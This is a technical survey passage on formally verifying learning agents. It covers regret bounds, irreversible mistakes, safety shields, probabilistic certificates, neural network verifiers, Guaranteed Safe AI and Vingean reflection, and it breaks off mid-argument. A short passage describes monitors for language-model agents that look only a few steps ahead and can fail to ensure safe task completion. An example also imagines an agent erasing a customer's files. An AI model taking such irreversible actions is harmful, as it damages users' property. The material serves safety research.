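$$R_T \le \frac{C}{\eta} + \frac{\eta bV}{2} + \Delta + h\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{T}{b}\Big\rceil + N_b + 1\Big) + bS + h(S+1).$$

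Here $b$ is the run cap, the number of tasks for which the idealised algorithm normally keeps a card before choosing again, and $N_b$ allows for extra breaks between runs. $S$ is the number of times the comparison procedure switches cards. The response scale $h$ is roughly the loss that a switch can cause while the environment is still reacting to earlier actions. Δ is the sum of these terms:

| Term | What it covers |
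|---|---|
| Generation | Useful cards that the agent hasn't written or kept |
| Deployment | Differences between the real and idealised runs, for the agent and for the comparison procedure |
| Representation | What the comparison procedure loses if it has to work through a sequence of cards |
| Displacement | Tasks that the agent gives up while it prepares |
| Calibration | Differences between the scores the algorithm sees and the true losses |

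Li and colleagues derive bounds for generation and deployment from simpler conditions. Suppose the agent makes $k$ attempts to write a useful card, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least ρ, whatever has failed before. If $n$ tasks follow, and a successful card is within δ of the ideal on each, the generation term is at most

$$n\big(\delta + (1-\rho)^k\big),$$

plus any tasks lost to delay. With ρ = 1/2, ten attempts and δ = 0, this comes to about 1 task in 1,000.

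Deployment is harder to control because a small deviation can change everything later. If the distribution of the real agent's next state differs from the idealised one by at most ε, the total effect over T tasks can be as large as $T^2\varepsilon$. With 10,000 tasks and ε = 0.0001, that is 10,000, enough for the agent to fail every task. A much better bound holds if deviations have a limited effect on later scores and occur only when the agent uses part of a limited budget.

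Li and colleagues warn that a fixed run cap leaves a term in the per-task regret bound that doesn't shrink, so the theorem can also fail to give low regret when nothing seems wrong. With a response scale of 1 and a run cap of 10, the bound includes a loss of 1 for every run of ten tasks, so it never falls below 0.1 per task. The cap therefore has to grow with the number of tasks. If it grows as the cube root of that number, a million tasks allow runs of 100, and this term falls to about 0.01. But longer runs increase the selection term and the loss from late switches.

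### What Lean checks about reflective agents

All thirteen numbered results in the paper have Lean proofs, which the audit found to use only the three standard axioms. Most of the seven bounds are assumptions of the theorem, and as with Jingyuan Li's "bridges", the proofs don't establish that they hold. Lean has checked that the seven bounds imply low regret, that the probability distributions match, and that no source of regret is left out.

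It has also checked an example in which the assumptions hold together, so the theorem isn't vacuous. The agent should return the bit it receives, but starts with two programs that return the wrong number. It fails the first $k$ tasks, and after each one it makes a repair attempt that succeeds half the time. A validator tests both possible inputs, so it never accepts a wrong program. The agent then faces $k^2$ more tasks, and on the first of these a faulty check spoils a correct answer a quarter of the time. Its expected total loss is

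$$k + k^2\,2^{-k} + \tfrac14\big(1 - 2^{-k}\big).$$

For $k = 10$ this is about 10.3 over 110 tasks. A comparison procedure that uses a better prompt before the first task loses nothing, so 10.3 is also the regret. The general theorem gives a bound of 27.3. A short calculation gives a tighter result in this example because the validator is perfect and the agent has nothing to learn about which card to use. The regret per task goes to zero as $k$ grows, but each $k$ has its own agent, which knows in advance how long it will work.

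The Lean files contain a separate bandit result that includes a lower bound on any learner's worst-case regret. The learner buys cards over several phases, pays for switching between them, and sees its losses only sometimes. For one phase with ten cards, a million tasks and feedback on 1% of them, the best achievable worst-case regret lies between about 247 and 384,000. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate but have very different constants.

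For a deployed coding agent, someone would have to establish the remaining assumptions. The agent's state must include everything that affects future scores, such as its memory, files and remaining budget. Its evaluator must also count failed test runs, because averaging only the successful ones would overstate performance. The hardest condition to verify may be that repair attempts keep succeeding after failures. Suppose the agent fixes half of all bugs on every attempt and can never fix the other half. Its success rate on first attempts is 50%. If every attempt had that same chance of success, the agent would fail on only 1 bug in 1,024 after ten attempts, but it actually fails on half of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of observations can't prove such a condition for every history.

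### Regret and expected utility

If an agent's utility is minus its total loss, regret is a difference in expected utility. A learner with low regret does nearly as well as the best member of the comparison class, though that member may itself do poorly. Suppose corridor A is blocked on odd days and corridor B on even days. A robot that picks a corridor at random has no regret on average against the two fixed choices, but it loses half its days, while a robot that takes B on odd days and A on even days would lose none. Adding rules to the class can improve its best member. With ten states and four actions there are about a million rules from states to actions, but the regret bound for multiplicative weights depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is 13.9. However, the algorithm needs to know the loss each rule would have incurred, which in an MDP depends on the states that the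 rule would have led to.

Utilities that aren't sums of losses cause a different problem. A robot that delivers either 0 or 200 parcels with equal probability has no expected regret, measured in parcels, against a procedure that always delivers 100. With the $\sqrt{n}$ utility from earlier, the robot gets 7.1 on average and the procedure gets 10.

The definition of counterfactual regret can express any utility over histories with values between 0 and 1, because a task's loss may depend on the whole history. As with backward induction, one can put the whole utility into the last step, here as a loss of 1 minus the utility. The regret then equals the shortfall in expected utility, which connects it to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. However, the total loss is at most 1, so the regret per task goes to zero for every agent as the number of tasks grows, even for one that always does its worst.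 Only a bound below 1 on the total regret would be informative.

A bound on total regret may also guarantee little about discounted reward. The bound of 303 for multiplicative weights allows a learner to do as badly as possible in each of the first 150 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, those rounds carry all but about a ten-millionth of the total weight. A theorem connecting a regret bound to the discounted rewards of an MDP would need to bound early losses or use a different measure of long-run value.

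### Mistakes that can't be undone

Suppose a robot enters a building with two ramps, one of which leads to a pit that it can't leave. The robot can't tell the ramps apart, so, as with the three unknown actions in the discussion of safe exploration, there is a version of the building in which it falls into the pit with probability at least 1/2. If it falls in, it fails all its $T$ tasks, while a procedure that always takes the other ramp fails none. The robot's expected regret in that building is at least $T/2$, so no learning algorithm can guarantee low counterfactual regret in this setting.

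Regret computed on the recorded costs does not reflect the problem. Once the robot is in the pit, every action costs 1, so a fixed action could have done better on the recorded list only at the first step. The robot's total regret is therefore at most 1.

Theorems about learners therefore exclude such cases by assumption. Zhang's Q-learning theorem requires that the learner can get from any state–action pair to any other. Li and colleagues' better deployment bound requires that a deviation has a limited effect on later scores. They write that justifying this requires showing that the environment mixes, resets or otherwise limits the influence of past actions. Deleting a bad card after a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because this doesn't restore a customer's files if the agent erased them while following the card.

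Even a mistake of limited duration can cause many failures. In a second machine-checked example, the agent tests each new program on $m$ random inputs, and a wrong program passes with probability $2^{-m}$. The agent always switches to the latest program that passed and keeps it for the next $N$ tasks, even if it fails. A wrong program that passes can therefore replace a correct one and fail $N$ tasks. With ten tests and 1,000 tasks, each wrong program has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, but the expected number of failures is still about one. The agents in this example run more tests when more tasks depend on the result, so that the regret per task still goes to zero.

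Choosing a weaker comparison class can also make regret low in the building with the ramps. If the class contains only a procedure that tosses a coin at the entrance, a robot that does the same has no regret, even though it ends up in the pit half the time.

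## Safety proofs for trained neural policies

Most learning agents today are neural networks, and convergence theorems like the one for Q-learning don't cover them. A safety proof avoids this problem because it concerns only the finished policy, or a program that checks the policy's actions. If the designers of the robot in the building with two ramps know where the pit is, they may be able to prove that the robot stays out of it, however it learned to drive.

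### A shield around the learner

A shield is a program that replaces a learner's action whenever the action could be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds that a shield should otherwise interfere as little as possible. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer combined this idea with theorem proving in a method they called justified speculative control. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the method uses two monitors. One allows only actions that are provably safe in a mathematical model, and the other checks whether the real system still behaves like the model. If it doesn't, the agent may try other actions, but they aren't guaranteed to be safe.

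Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point $e$. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$. At least once every $T$ seconds, the learner chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. The shield permits acceleration only if

$$x + vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

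The first three terms give the train's position after $T$ seconds of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with $A = B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, the train needs 20.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres to accelerate and then stop. With less than that, it has to brake immediately, which takes 200 metres.

The safety proof tracks $x + v^2/(2B)$, the point where the train would stop if it braked now. Braking doesn't move this point, and the shield allows acceleration only if the point stays at or before $e$. So if the train can stop in time at the start, it can still do so after any number of steps. This holds for a neural network of any size, since the shield only has to evaluate one inequality. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine programs with differential equations, can check the proof.

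The guarantee depends on the braking rate. Suppose the rails are wet and the train can brake at only 0.8 m/s². The shield lets the train accelerate for one second with 241 metres left, and the train then passes the stopping point at about 9 m/s. A monitor that compares the train with the model would detect the weak brakes only once the train was braking, which would be too late to stop in time. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that earlier methods gave no formal guarantee when the model was wrong.

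Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields start from cautious bounds and tighten them with measurements. If a train is guaranteed to brake at only 0.5 m/s², the shield reserves 400 metres for stopping from 20 m/s. Once measurements support 0.8 m/s², it reserves 250 metres. The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong, and the shield stops updating when these chances add up to a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. The agent must decide which measurements to use before it sees their values, or it could pick the ones that happen to look favourable. Feng and colleagues sketch a proof that the train then stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the model has the right form, for example that the track's slope doesn't change too abruptly.

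Vajjha and colleagues object that such methods leave the learning algorithm unverified. The safety theorem also does not guarantee that a train will reach its destination, since a train that never leaves the station satisfies it.

### Certificates that fall on average

When the environment is random, often the best one can hope for is a high probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. Calculating this probability exactly is generally intractable, as *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so researchers look for a certificate that bounds it from below. A common kind is a function $V$ that gives each state a non-negative number and meets three conditions:

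- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, where $\beta > 1$.
- In every other state outside the target where $V$ is below $\beta$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is lower by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

The agent then reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same bound for systems in continuous time.

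For the proof, we stop the process when the agent reaches the target or $V$ reaches $\beta$. Until then $V$ is a supermartingale, like the error measure in the Q-learning proof, so its average at the end is at most 1. If $V$ reaches $\beta$ with probability $q$, that average is also at least $\beta q$, so $q \le 1/\beta$. The process also can't go on forever, because $V$ decreases by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average and can't become negative, so the expected number of steps is at most $1/\varepsilon$.

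Suppose a robot starts at position 2 in a corridor, with a charger at 0 and a staircase at 6. At each step it moves one place towards the charger with probability 0.8 and one place away otherwise. Let $V = 2^{\text{position}-2}$. A step halves or doubles $V$, so its expected next value is

$$0.8 \cdot \tfrac12 V + 0.2 \cdot 2V = 0.8\,V.$$

$V$ is 1 at the start and 16 at the staircase, so the robot falls with probability at most 1/16, or 6.25%. The smallest expected drop in $V$ is 0.1, at position 1, so the robot needs at most ten steps on average. The true probability of falling is 0.37%. Using powers of 3 instead of 2 gives a better bound of 1.2%.

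If a history has utility 1 when the robot reaches the charger safely and 0 otherwise, this certificate implies that the policy's expected utility is at least 0.94. But the proof doesn't compare the policy with any other, so it neither shows that the policy is optimal nor bounds its regret. A robot that moved towards the charger 90% of the time would do better.

For a neural policy, $V$ is usually a second neural network, trained to meet the conditions. A verifier then has to establish that these conditions hold at infinitely many states. It can do this by checking a grid of points, with enough margin to cover the gaps between them. With 100 points per dimension, this takes 10,000 checks for two state variables and a trillion for six. If the check fails, the policy may be unsafe. *Training with Hard Constraints* describes developers who keep retraining the controller with little guidance on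 what to change. *VeRecycle* (2025) is meant to save some of this work by reusing guarantees after the system changes.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

Neural network verifiers answer questions of the form: if the inputs lie in this range, can the output ever be bad? Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, give a tiny example with inputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1:

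$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,b-a), \qquad y = 2h_2 - h_1$$

The value of $y$ can't lie between 4 and 5, because $h_1$ is between 0 and 3 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 1, which means $y$ is at most 2. These bounds aren't enough to prove that $y \le 1$, because they ignore that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same inputs. We can prove it by splitting into cases. If $b \ge a$, then $y = b - 4a \le 1$. If $b < a$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = -(2a+b) \le 0$.

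A network with 300 such neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ cases, so verifiers split only where simpler bounds fail. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this gets. The table shows some of the benchmarks, with the average time limit per question:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Time limit |
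|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 seconds |
| Certifies the safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 90 seconds |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The first two benchmarks check certificates without the randomness. The quadrotor's certificate, for instance, has to fall along every trajectory instead of on average.

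The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A network's size is a poor guide to difficulty, since some VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel vary. On much smaller image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

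### From one step to every step

A bound on one network output isn't enough to prove that a system stays safe over time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a tool called Vehicle. Vehicle passes a property of the network to a verifier and exports the same property to a proof assistant, where the user proves that the whole system is safe if the property holds.

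In their first example, a neural network steers a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, the network adjusts the car's sideways velocity according to the last two sensor readings, $s_{t-1}$ and $s_t$. The verifier has to prove that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the adjustment is $s_{t-1} - 2s_t + \delta_t$ for some error $\delta_t$ smaller than 1.25. If $p_t$ is the car's position, $w_t$ the wind and $e_t$ the sensor error, substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old positions and leaves

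$$p_{t+1} = (w_{t+1} - w_t) + e_{t-1} - 2e_t + \delta_t.$$

The right-hand side is smaller than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3. The car is therefore less than 3 from the middle of the road and the next reading is below 3.25, so the network's property applies again at the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

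The second example is a network that chooses antibiotic doses from a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, or about 9,100 parameters. The Marabou verifier checks the network, and about 1,200 lines of Rocq extend the result to all future times. The key property is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a limit of 30.

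Rocq doesn't check Marabou's answer, which enters the proof as a declared axiom, so it's important that the exported property is the right one. The printed files have two problems. The first is in the car example, where the network's inputs have to be rescaled. The Agda and Imandra files use $(x+4)/8$, but the Rocq file omits the brackets and has `x + 4/8`, which means $x + 0.5$. The Rocq axiom therefore makes a different claim about the network.

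The other problem concerns the dosing network. The main theorem assumes that the key property holds at every concentration up to and including 30. At 30, the only permissible dose is zero, but the exported axioms require a dose greater than 0 and less than 0.001, because Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt the property to Marabou's limited handling of strict inequalities. As printed, the axioms therefore contradict the theorem's assumption, although the excess dose is less than 0.00005, which is medically irrelevant.

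### Checking the verifier's answer

If a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. A claim that there is no counterexample is harder to check, and verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN, none for vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Even counterexamples can be disputed, because rounding can make an input violate the property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another.

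As with linear programming, the remedy is to make the tool supply a certificate. In the tiny network, a certificate for $y \le 1$ needs a set of multipliers for each of the two cases. Marabou can produce such certificates, but its original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved its mathematical core correct. Their checker is slower than the original, and they have not yet proved the whole program correct.

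George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, moved more of the work into Lean. On 30 questions about a network that reads handwritten digits, their Lean program established 6 properties in 14 seconds, while an unverified solver established 13 in 8 seconds. Those 6 aren't theorems in the usual sense, because the program computes with ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel can't reason about, so users have to trust the compiled code. George and colleagues also defined floating-point arithmetic inside Lean, but with that definition one stage of a search for a stable controller took about 20 minutes, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

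Certificates for random systems are further behind. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that the new verifiers with probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from competitors as a longer-term goal.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and others want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines what counts as safe; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already listed a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the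 property to prove as the inputs to any formal verification. The 2024 proposal is ambitious because it applies this method to systems that act in the open world.

Critics argue that the world model and the specification are the hard part, and that better verifiers won't help much with either. The train's shield needs a few equations of motion and a reliable braking rate, but nobody has comparable equations for how a customer will react to an email. Even the quadrotor benchmark replaces the physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it, so a proof of stability applies to that network's approximation of the physics.

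Dalrymple and others reply that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, and that it can overestimate the dangers where details are missing. Adaptive shields work this way, and they show that a cautious model can become less restrictive as evidence comes in. This is a good answer for trains, but for an agent with internet access it is much less clear that anyone can list the relevant effects, and a model cautious enough to cover the unknown ones might rule out almost every action.

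A different objection comes from *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which proves that no fixed verifier can certify every safe system once the systems become complex enough. This seems less serious to me because a developer needs only one useful system that the verifier can certify, and can discard the others.

The specification may be the harder problem, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verified checkers, which then exposed errors in widely used solvers. People reviewed only the specifications, and Philipp acknowledges that a wrong one could still pass review. AI is less reliable at writing specifications. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, its translations from ordinary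 language into logic usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning.

The same survey finds that monitors are the only one of these methods already used for language-model agents, and that they look only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The train's shield avoids this problem because it permits only actions that leave a safe way to continue.

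## What a connected proof would need

The train's shield depends on one theorem about one inequality. A proof that runs from preferences to a learner's behaviour needs at least five theorems, and each must prove what the next one assumes. The table lists the strongest machine-checked result for each step.

| Link | Result | Proof assistant | Main assumptions | Gap to the next link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
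| Preferences to reward | Temporal γ-indifference yields a Markov reward (Bowling and colleagues) | Lean | One-shot preference axioms for lotteries over finite histories | Policies can run forever |
| Reward to optimal policy | No policy beats the best fixed rule from states to actions (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz) | Isabelle/HOL | Finite MDP with γ below 1 | One value per state, where Q-learning has one per action |
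| Learner to policy | Q-learning's estimates converge almost surely (Zhang) | Lean | Finite MDP, fixed behaviour policy that keeps trying everything, certain step sizes | The learner never acts on its estimates |
| Behaviour while learning | Regret bounds for two bandit algorithms (Degenne and Rauber) | Lean | A fixed reward distribution for each arm, and no states | No bound for an unknown MDP, and no program |
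| Program | A solver that computes near-optimal policies (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz) | Isabelle/HOL | Every transition probability as an input | The program doesn't learn |

The choice of result in the last two rows is debatable. The regret theorem for reflective agents covers much more than bandits, but its user has to supply seven bounds. The learner by Merten and colleagues is the only one with both a regret bound and verified code, but it has no states either.

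The first three links fit together fairly well. Bowling and colleagues attach each reward to an observation and the action that follows it. If the agent can see the state, this becomes a reward for a state and an action, as in the next two theorems.

### A joining theorem for a finite MDP

In words, the theorem that joins the first three links would be roughly this:

> Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and an agent's preferences over lotteries on finite histories satisfy the one-shot axioms and temporal γ-indifference, with the same γ below 1 for every transition. Then each state–action pair has a reward such that the expected discounted total ranks the lotteries as the agent does. If a Q-learner receives these rewards in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, under the conditions of Zhang's theorem, then with probability one its greedy policy is optimal by the agent's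 preferences from some time on.

"Optimal by the agent's own preferences" needs a definition, because the preferences rank finite histories and a policy can run forever. Let $L_n(\pi)$ be the lottery over the first $n$ steps under policy π, and pick two histories with $B \succ W$. (If there are none, the agent is indifferent to everything and any policy will do.) Then π is optimal if, for every starting state, every other policy σ and every δ between 0 and 1, all sufficiently large $n$ satisfy

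$$(1-\delta)\,L_n(\pi) + \delta B \;\succsim\; (1-\delta)\,L_n(\sigma) + \delta W.$$

So σ may be slightly ahead after $n$ steps, but an arbitrarily small side bet eventually makes up the difference. Without the side bet, the definition would distinguish between some policies with equal values, as Bowling and colleagues' comparison of running totals does. The definition also uses only preferences, so a reader can judge it without knowing what a value function is.

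The proof has four steps:

1. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues provides the rewards. If their Lean version assumes the expected-utility theorem for histories, someone has to prove that first.
2. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, everything after step $n$ changes the discounted total by at most $\gamma^n R/(1-\gamma)$. With $R = 1$ and γ = 0.9, that is 0.0003 after 100 steps. The utility of $L_n(\pi)$ therefore approaches the policy's value, and a policy with the highest value is optimal in the sense above.
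3. No policy, random or history-dependent, has a higher value than $v^*$. To connect this to Q-learning, one shows that $v^*(s) = \max_a q^*(s,a)$. Both sides are fixed points of the same Bellman operator, which has only one.
4. Q-learning's estimates converge to $q^*$. Let Δ be the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one in the same state. Once every estimate is within less than Δ/2 of the truth, no worse action can look best.

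For the machine that breaks down, the smallest gap in value between competing actions is between repairing (5.25) and waiting (4.73). The learner's greedy policy is therefore to run and repair once every estimate is within 0.26 of its true value.

The third step would take the most work because there is no routine way to import an Isabelle proof into Lean. TorchLean's *Measure-Theoretic Discounted MDPs (Markov Kernels)* comes with a Lean proof that the Bellman operator is a contraction. The comparison with history-dependent policies would be harder to redo in Lean.

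Temporal γ-indifference is a stronger assumption than it looks. It puts any transition in front of any history, so the agent has to rank histories that can't happen, such as one in which the machine breaks while resting. Bowling and colleagues allow γ to vary between transitions, but Zhang's theorem doesn't. Someone also has to work out the rewards. An error in every reward can grow tenfold when γ = 0.9, so the machine's rewards need to be right to within about 0.026 for the learner to end up with the right policy.

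An owner could choose actions by coin toss for $N$ steps and then follow whatever policy looks best. The theorem implies that, for any $\delta > 0$, some $N$ is large enough that this policy is optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. But $N$ depends on the transition probabilities, which the owner doesn't know. Choosing $N$ in advance requires a convergence rate, and proving a regret bound from that rate would take fairly little further work.

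### Four ways to write down a probability

Running a working machine leaves it working with probability 0.8. The projects in this field store that fact in different ways:

| Representation | What it stores | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain function | The real numbers 0.8 and 0.2, with proofs that they are non-negative and sum to 1 | Li's lotteries |
| Mass function | The same numbers in a library type that also allows countably many outcomes | Parsert and Kaliszyk's lotteries |
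| Finite computable distribution | The fractions 4/5 and 1/5 | MDPLib |
| Probability kernel | For each current state, a probability for every measurable set of next states | Mathlib's distributions over infinite histories |

*Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) defines a kernel from $X$ to $Y$ as a function $\kappa$ that gives each point of $X$ a measure on $Y$, such that $\kappa(x)(B)$ is a measurable function of $x$ for every measurable set $B$. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel that checks Lean's proofs. The paper's first example is a weather model with the same numbers as the machine, in which the day after a good day is also good with probability 0.8. When there are finitely many states and every set of states is measurable, the measurability condition holds automatically.

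For finitely many outcomes, all four representations contain the same information, and on paper nobody notices the switch from one to another. In Lean, each switch requires a conversion function and proofs that it preserves whatever the next theorem uses. The joining theorem would need at least these translation lemmas:

- Averages: the integral over the kernel's measure equals the weighted sum.
- Mixtures: converting a 60/40 mixture of two lotteries gives the 60/40 mixture of the converted lotteries.
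- Chaining: drawing twice from kernels matches multiplying transition matrices.
- Histories: the distribution over infinite histories gives each finite history the product of its step probabilities.

The last lemma still needed would connect the preference theorem to the Q-learning theorem by showing that both give a finite history the same probability. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) factors this probability into one term for the policy's choices and one for the environment's responses. Suppose the coin-tossing owner runs the machine twice, and it keeps working the first time and breaks the second. The owner's choices contribute 0.5 · 0.5 and the machine contributes 0.8 · 0.2, so the probability is 0.04. This number is one of the probabilities in a finite lottery in the preference theorem, and the measure of the set of all infinite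 histories that begin this way in the Q-learning theorem.

MDPLib already has one bridge of this kind. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* describes a conversion from the library's distributions to points of Mathlib's standard simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The conversion maps different distributions to different points, and averages to Mathlib's convex combinations. Lean can't execute it, but only proofs have to use it, and programs can keep using fractions. A second bridge, from the simplex to measures, would connect MDPLib to the kernels.

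Even two kernels can fail to compose directly in Lean, because it treats the pairs ((state, action), next state) and (state, (action, next state)) as different types. Degenne explains that chaining three kernels in the two possible orders therefore gives results that one can't compare without a conversion. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, ran into this problem when stating the theorem, where textbooks chain the first $n$ kernels with three dots. Marion also found that Lean doesn't automatically accept an element of the space for step $n + 1 - 1$ as an element of the space for step $n$. Isabelle's version avoids this second problem by using the same space at every step.

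### What Mathlib has and lacks

| Tool | In Mathlib? | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions over infinite histories | Yes | Saying that a learner converges with probability one |
| Conditional expectation | Yes | Saying that noise averages to zero given the past |
| Martingale convergence | Yes | Proving that a learner's errors settle down |
| Measurable selection | Apparently not | Optimal policies with infinitely many actions |
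| Belief states | Only the update for one observation | Agents that can't see the state |
| Random choices from a seed | Not in January 2026 | Connecting random policies to programs |

Marion's theorem suits learning agents because each step's kernel can depend on the whole history so far. Murjani and Patel note that Mathlib directly supports environments with memory, though one might expect this construction to be the most laborious part of modelling them. Marion's theorem also gives a distribution over the future from any finite history, whereas the Isabelle version only builds one measure on the whole space. A proof about dynamic consistency would need these distributions from finite histories, since it compares plans partway through.

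Ying and Degenne (2022) added Doob's martingale convergence theorems to Mathlib and built the general definition of conditional expectation to do so. That definition characterises conditional expectation by its averages over every event that the past determines and doesn't give a formula, so Zhang had to work hard to derive the weighted sum for a finite Markov chain. Zhang mentions another Lean project, on learning theory, that used a special proof to avoid conditional expectation altogether. If Mathlib had the weighted-sum formula for finite chains, later projects could skip both the derivation and the special proof.

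With continuous states, a policy can be optimal in every state and still not define a probability distribution over histories. Suppose the state is a battery charge between 0 and 1, and two actions are tied for best at every charge. An optimal policy can then choose either action at each charge. If the charges where it takes the first action form a set too irregular to have a well-defined length, the probability that a random charge leads to the first action is undefined.

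With finitely many actions, one can number them and always take the first of the best ones, which gives a measurable policy whenever the action values are measurable. With infinitely many actions, one generally needs a measurable selection theorem, which guarantees that some measurable choice exists. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) uses one because its agent chooses among probability distributions over actions. The proof shows that the best achievable value varies continuously with the state, selects a measurable policy that attains it, and then applies Banach's fixed-point theorem.

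Mathlib's *The Borel sigma-algebra on Polish spaces* covers several deep results about measurable sets in well-behaved spaces such as the real line, but no selection theorem. TorchLean's definitions allow continuous states but leave the measurability of policies to the proofs. Zhang suspects that many published results about infinite state spaces will turn out to need extra assumptions once somebody checks these details.

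If the agent can't see the state, it can act on a belief state, which is a probability distribution over states. Suppose the machine is broken with probability 0.2, and a warning lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if it is broken and 0.1 if it works. The probability that the machine is broken and the lamp is on is 0.18, and the overall probability that the lamp is on is 0.26. So if the owner sees the lamp come on, the probability that the machine is broken rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

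Mathlib's *Posterior kernel* defines this update for general spaces. Drawing the hidden state and then the observation gives the same joint distribution as drawing the observation first and then the state from the updated belief. For a belief-state MDP, the update must also account for the action and depend measurably on the old belief, and replacing hidden states with beliefs must not change the value. Degenne's work should help with measurability because it proves the underlying theorem for whole families of distributions at once.

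The formula also fails for observations that the current belief rules out. It gives 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the new "belief" has a total probability of 0. Murjani and Patel had to add an assumption to one of their theorems for this reason.

That theorem shows how hidden states complicate learning. The example has two actions, waiting and running. In one model of the environment, the first observation is a cue, left or right, and running later reveals the same cue. In the other model, every observation is a fair coin toss. An agent that always waits sees fair coin tosses under both models. It reaches each of the first model's two memory states with probability 1/2, but its odds between the two models never change. Running once could settle the question, because seeing "right" after a "left" cue is impossible in the first model.

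Murjani and Patel checked both the general theorem and this example in Lean. They needed no measure theory because everything concerns finite histories. They rely on the literature for the claim that beliefs converge with probability one. They also give a fast algorithm that finds the missing experiment for two candidate models. Its results matched a brute-force search on all 3,700 pairs they tried, but they don't list it among their Lean results.

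**Programs.** A theorem treats a random choice as a distribution, whereas a program draws a random number and computes the choice from it. The connection is simple with two actions. If the first should have probability 0.7, the program takes it when a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.7. Vandikas (2026), in *Randomization Lemma*, asked on Lean's forum about the general version and learned that Mathlib didn't have it yet, although someone had submitted a version for kernels.

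Zhang's step sizes, $1/(t+2)^\nu$, would be an obstacle to an exact Q-learning program, because almost all of them are irrational when ν is a fraction below 1. They are all rational when ν = 1, but Zhang left that case for later.

### Agents that reason about their successors

In the work described so far, a person uses a proof assistant to reason about an agent. A different problem arises if the agent has to do the reasoning itself, for example because it may replace its own software. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares study this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They assume that the new version of the agent is the better reasoner, so the old version can't predict everything it will do. The old version must instead decide whether to trust the new version's reasoning in general.

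Suppose the new version acts only after it has found a proof, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. The old version also reasons in $T$. To approve the update, it has to get from "$T$ proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe". This step looks harmless, but Löb's theorem, from 1955, gets in the way:

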